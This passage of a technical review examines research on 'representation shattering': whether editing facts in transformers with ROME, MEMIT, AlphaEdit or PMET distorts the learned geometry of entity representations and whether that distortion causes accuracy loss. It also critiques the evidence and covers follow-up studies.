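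When the underlying order is a line, the representations form a line. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, gave a one-block transformer a hidden ranking of 10, 15 or 20 entities and trained it only on comparisons between adjacent ones. The model learned to compare distant entities too, and its entity vectors lined up by rank. With 15 entities, the correlation between rank and position along the main axis was 0.96. Singh's explanation is that weight decay favours small weights, and the smallest vectors that keep adjacent entities a fixed distance apart in the right order lie on a straight line. The line never formed without weight decay. When it did form, it faded later in training, along with accuracy on distant pairs, whereas Nishi's rings were clearest towards the end.

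Singh found the line in the entity vectors themselves, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues found their shapes in the node vectors. In both studies the model had only one structure to store. This supports the idea that Nishi's entity vectors hold three orders at once, and that none is visible until a relation selects it.

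## Editing facts to see whether the rings matter

If the model uses its rings to answer questions, then damage to a ring should come with wrong answers. Nishi and colleagues tested this by editing single facts in the trained model, then measuring its accuracy and the distances between its representations. Their hypothesis, representation shattering, is that an edit distorts the learned geometry to fit the new fact in. The distortion grows with the distance between the old answer and the new one, and it explains why the model gets other facts wrong.

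### How ROME changes a fact

Their main editing method was ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and three colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME treats an MLP layer as a store of keys and values. The layer's first weight matrix, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a longer one, the key *k*. The second weight matrix, *W*, turns the key into the layer's output, the value *v* = *Wk*. Under this interpretation, the key identifies the entity and the value holds the information stored in the model about it.

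To choose a layer, Nishi and colleagues estimated how much each MLP layer's output at the entity token contributes to the right answer. Across 100 random prompts the first layer contributed more than the second, so they edited the first. An edit has three steps:

1. ROME places the entity after many random contexts and averages the resulting keys, which gives *k*₁.
2. It searches for a value, *v*₁, that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to the model's output on other prompts, and the search stops once the new answer is the top prediction.
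3. It changes *W* so that *k*₁ produces *v*₁.

The change to *W* is the product of one column of numbers and one row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. Its effect on the layer's output for any key *k* is

(*v*₁ − *Wk*₁) × (*k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₁),

where *C* records which directions the keys commonly use. The first factor is the change that the edited entity needs. The second is a number that depends on how much *k* overlaps with *k*₁. It equals 1 for *k*₁ itself, and for other keys it is usually smaller but rarely zero. A single edit therefore pushes the layer's output along the same line for almost every input, by different amounts.

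In Nishi's model the overlap is hard to avoid, because the keys for all 2,048 entities are vectors of only 96 numbers (four times the model's width, as is usual in nanoGPT). According to a calculation that isn't in the paper, a typical other key gets about a tenth (1/√96) of the change made to the edited key's output. The same calculation gives about 1 per cent for GPT-2 XL, whose keys have 6,400 numbers. Edits to the small model probably affect other entities more than edits to a large one do.

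Edits to facts in one cyclic order can also affect facts in another. ROME takes the key at the entity token, before the model has processed the relation, so it can't confine the change to one relation.

### Two types of edit

A corrective edit corrects a wrong answer the model has learned, and a counterfactual edit replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The edit distance is the number of steps between the old and new answers in the fact's cyclic order. In the eight-entity example, order I begins 1, 4, 7, 2, 8, and (1, I_C2, 7) is a fact. Changing the answer from 7 to 2 has distance 1, and changing it to 8 has distance 2. Nishi and colleagues tried 25 counterfactual edits at each distance from 1 to 4.

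Correcting one fact with ROME lowered direct recall by about 22 percentage points on average, and accuracy on compositions by about 30. The damage from counterfactual edits grew with the distance of the edit. In the edited order, direct recall fell by 1.49 points at distance 1, 67.01 at distance 2, 77.07 at distance 3 and 77.94 at distance 4, where the model got only about one question in five right.

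The other two orders lost nearly the same amount, although repairing the edited circle never requires changing them. The retain order did barely better than the test order, so giving ROME examples of what to preserve didn't help much.

Even the edits of distance 1 caused a larger loss than swapping two neighbours on the circle would explain. Such a swap would accommodate the new fact by changing 30 facts, or about 0.2 per cent of the facts in that order. The actual loss was about eight times as large, and even the test order lost 1.75 points.

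Correcting an error does about 15 times as much harm as introducing a small one, and edit distance may be the reason. A corrective edit moves the model from its wrong answer to the right one. If a little under a third of those wrong answers were two or more steps off, the average loss would be about 22 points. This is a guess, but ROME's procedure does not depend on whether the new answer is true.

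### Measuring the distortion

To put a number on shattering, Nishi and colleagues calculated the distances between the representations of every pair of entities, before and after an edit. They then compared the two tables of distances:

R = ‖D_edited − D_original‖ / ‖D_original‖

The double bars stand for the overall size of a table. R is 0 if no distance changes. The 2024 preprint used distances along the links of an Isomap graph instead and did not divide by the original size.

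For the ROME edits above, the paper reports average R values of 1.80, 21.93, 26.22 and 27.90 at distances 1 to 4. The values have no stated unit but are probably percentages. If they were plain ratios, 1.80 would mean that distances had typically changed by nearly twice their own length, even though the model still answered almost every question correctly.

R measures any change in distances, whether or not it breaks the ring. If a ring doubled in size and kept its shape, R would be 1 (100 per cent), even though every entity would still have the same neighbours.

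Across the corrective edits, a straight-line relationship with R accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in accuracy loss (r² = 0.905). In the preprint, the researchers also plotted the representations of three edited models, chosen for their high, middling and low accuracy. The most accurate model kept its ring, and the ring was more distorted in the other two.

### Does shattering explain the damage?

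The correlation is strong, but it doesn't establish the hypothesis that the answers go wrong because the geometry breaks. We should expect some correlation even if the ring's shape doesn't matter. The edit changes the first MLP layer, and Nishi and colleagues measure the representations at the second attention layer, between the edit and the output. Some of the edit's effect bypasses that attention layer, but much of it passes through, so an edit that changes many answers will usually change many representations too.

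A larger weight change could cause both effects, even in a model with no rings. In the formula for ROME, the change to each key's output is proportional to (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁). If this vector is longer for a more distant answer, every representation moves further, so R goes up and accuracy goes down.

Nishi and colleagues argue that varying the edit distance approximates an intervention, though they claim no formal proof. They chose the distance themselves, and when they raised it, both the distortion and the damage increased. This is stronger evidence than the correlation across corrective edits, because it makes it likely that edit distance causes both effects. But they didn't vary the distortion directly, and the size of the weight change probably varied with the distance, so the weight change may have caused the damage independently of the distortion. One could test this by comparing ROME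 edits with random weight changes of the same size, or by putting the original representations back into an edited model and checking whether its accuracy recovers.

The pattern across distances also fits the hypothesis less well than the summary "more distance, more shattering" suggests. Most of the change comes between distances 1 and 2, which account for about five sixths of the accuracy loss seen at distance 4 and nearly three quarters of R. On a smooth loop, an answer two steps away is only about twice as far as one a single step away, yet R rises twelvefold and then grows much more slowly. The distances tested are also a tiny part of the ring, whose farthest point is 1,024 steps away, so the results don't show whether moving an answer to the opposite side does more damage than moving it four steps.

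Nishi and colleagues repeated the edits with three later methods. MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) can insert many facts at once and spread the changes over several layers. Its formula balances the new facts against existing keys instead of forcing an exact match. AlphaEdit restricts the weight change to directions that should not affect the knowledge to be preserved. PMET (Precise Model Editing in a Transformer) separates the MLP layer's contribution from that of attention more carefully when calculating the new value.

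The table shows the results for the test order.

| Method | Recall lost, distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 | R, distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 67.00 | 76.12 | 77.90 | 21.89 | 26.52 | 28.68 |
| MEMIT | 51.85 | 63.96 | 70.26 | 7.49 | 8.35 | 7.70 |
| AlphaEdit | 47.53 | 59.57 | 66.09 | 6.89 | 7.60 | 6.99 |
| PMET | 43.40 | 44.29 | 52.67 | 6.14 | 5.75 | 6.31 |

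The paper concludes that the link between distance and shattering is robust across all the methods. The link holds when comparing distance 1 with the rest, since R is below 2 at distance 1 for ROME, MEMIT and PMET. After distance 2 or 3, it mostly fails for the newer methods. With MEMIT and AlphaEdit, R falls from distance 3 to distance 4 while the model loses about six more points.

R doesn't predict the damage across methods either. In the edited order, MEMIT loses 67.04 points at distance 3 with an R of 9.32, about a third of ROME's R at that distance. ROME loses almost the same amount, 67.01 points, at distance 2 with an R of 21.93. Either some kinds of distortion do far more harm than others, or much of the distortion R measures under ROME is harmless.

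The newer methods did much better on corrective edits. Direct recall on the test order fell by 21.83 points with ROME, compared with 6.54 with MEMIT, 3.75 with AlphaEdit and 2.01 with PMET. So the finding that even a correction badly damages the model applies mainly to ROME.

### How the pictures select their points

The paper also shows rings breaking up as the edit distance increases. In one series, the researchers started with the correctly learned fact (1154, I_C1, 567) and replaced 567 with answers one to four steps away.

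For the tidier plots, the researchers use the model's answers to choose the points. They first query the unedited model for all the neighbours of the edited entity in the relevant order. They then query the edited model with each of those neighbours and the edited relation, and collect its answers. Isomap's distance table includes only those answers. This yields at most eight entities, too few to draw a whole ring, so the researchers presumably repeated the procedure around the circle.

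This makes the plots hard to interpret after an edit. If an edited model gives wrong answers, the procedure selects the wrong points, which may be part of why the plot looks broken. The tidy plots are therefore not independent evidence that damage to the geometry causes the errors. The raw Isomap plots are better evidence because they don't use the answers. They are harder to read, but they also show the points flattening and clustering as the edit distance grows.

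### Months and cities in pretrained models

Nishi and colleagues then tested the idea on models trained on ordinary text. They made 36 MEMIT edits to facts about the order of the months in Llama 3 8B Instruct, using questions about which month comes a given number of months after another. As the edit distance increased from 1 to 3, the ring of months became more distorted and the model's scores on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell. These distances cover half the possible range, because no two months are more than six apart.

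Nishi and his coauthors found the same relation between distance and distortion in Mamba 2.8B, which isn't a transformer and processes text by updating a running state. They couldn't run MMLU-Redux on it because it isn't trained to follow instructions. The preprint's version of the months experiment used GPT-2 and had a different threshold. The months kept their ring arrangement after edits of distance 1 to 3 but lost it at 4 and 5, and accuracy on a reasoning task dropped noticeably at distance 4.

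The Llama result shows that the effect isn't limited to invented entities, but it doesn't show whether a scrambled ring causes wrong answers or results from them. The researchers measured the ring at the last token of the prompt, after layer 19, the earliest layer where it was clear. In the closely related model that Feucht and colleagues studied, the ring appeared at the position of the calculation only after the model had done the sum. If the same is true here, the ring at layer 19 represents the answer and could be scrambled because the answer is wrong.

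Nishi and colleagues also tested facts that form a tree. They took the five most populous cities in each of five European countries and used ROME to move them to other countries in GPT-2 XL, for example placing Paris in Spain or in the United Kingdom. An Isomap plot of the 25 cities and their countries showed no visible tree, so the researchers measured edit distance on the model's own map, where Spain is closer to France than the United Kingdom is. Both Paris edits made the whole map collapse inward, and the move to the United Kingdom distorted it more. Across all 25 cities, R was on average 1.148 times as large for a move to the farthest country as for a move to the nearest.

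A 15 per cent difference is small, and because no tree was visible, there was no known shape to shatter. The experiment supports the idea that longer moves disturb the representations more, but a larger weight change would explain that just as well.

### What later research did with the idea

Takahashi and colleagues tested a closely related idea, although they don't cite Nishi's paper. They trained GPT-2-type models with 6, 12 and 24 layers on artificial graphs of 200 entities and 50 relations, then edited them with ROME. Some graphs had evenly spread links, and others had a few highly connected entities. For each edit, the researchers measured how far the edited entity's vector moved and how much accuracy the model lost. The two were positively correlated in five of the six models. The correlations were about 0.3 in the models trained on evenly linked graphs, and 0.64 and 0.71 in the two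 smaller models trained on graphs with highly connected entities. The 24-layer model trained on the latter graphs showed no significant correlation.

The damage was much more local than in Nishi's model. Only 17 to 57 per cent of the other facts about the edited entity survived, compared with at least 99 per cent of the facts that shared only the edited fact's relation. This makes sense because facts about the same entity share a key in ROME. Takahashi and colleagues confirmed that the weight change pushed those facts harder than facts about other entities. In the 24-layer model of the more uneven graph, the difference was modest, with average pushes of 5.9 and 4.7, but almost all the facts about other entities still survived.

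So a large push doesn't always break a fact, possibly because of how closely the answers are spaced. Nishi's model has to distinguish 2,048 entities using 24 numbers, so a small shift could turn one answer into its neighbour. Takahashi and colleagues found some support for this in their own models. The damaged facts tended to have answers in more crowded regions, though the differences were mostly small. If spacing is the main reason, Nishi's setup exaggerates how far damage would spread in models with more room between entities.

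*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* cites Nishi's paper and uses the term "representation shattering", but it tests a different measure of distortion. A language model's representations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a change of a given size is much larger relative to normal variation in the directions that vary little. The paper measures this relative change as edits accumulate and compares it with four measures of editing performance. With ROME, more distortion correlated with worse performance on all four measures (rank correlations between −0.86 and −0.91). The correlation was significant for three of the four with MEMIT and for none with AlphaEdit.

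These correlations have a weakness similar to the one in Nishi's results. They come from successive points in a series of edits, and each edit can add both distortion and damage, so the two would tend to rise together even if neither caused the other. The paper describes its theory as a falsifiable hypothesis. Its firmer, practical finding is that a method that retrieves new facts from an external store, without changing the weights, did better than every weight-editing method in the comparison.

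Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, cite Nishi's paper for the premise that disrupting a model's geometry can impair its general abilities, and propose an editing method meant to preserve that geometry. The method penalises weight changes most heavily in the directions where the keys vary most, and steers each new edit away from the keys of earlier ones. After 500 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, scores on three language tasks stayed within about one to two per cent of the original. With two of the competing methods, scores had dropped to nearly zero after 100 edits, and with a third they had by 500.

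That is a strong practical result, but it supports the shattering hypothesis only indirectly. The penalty that Liu and colleagues describe as protecting the geometry is mathematically the same as the average squared change in the layer's output on ordinary inputs. Keeping this change small tends to preserve the shape of the representations, but it would also tend to preserve the model's answers even if the shape had no effect on them.
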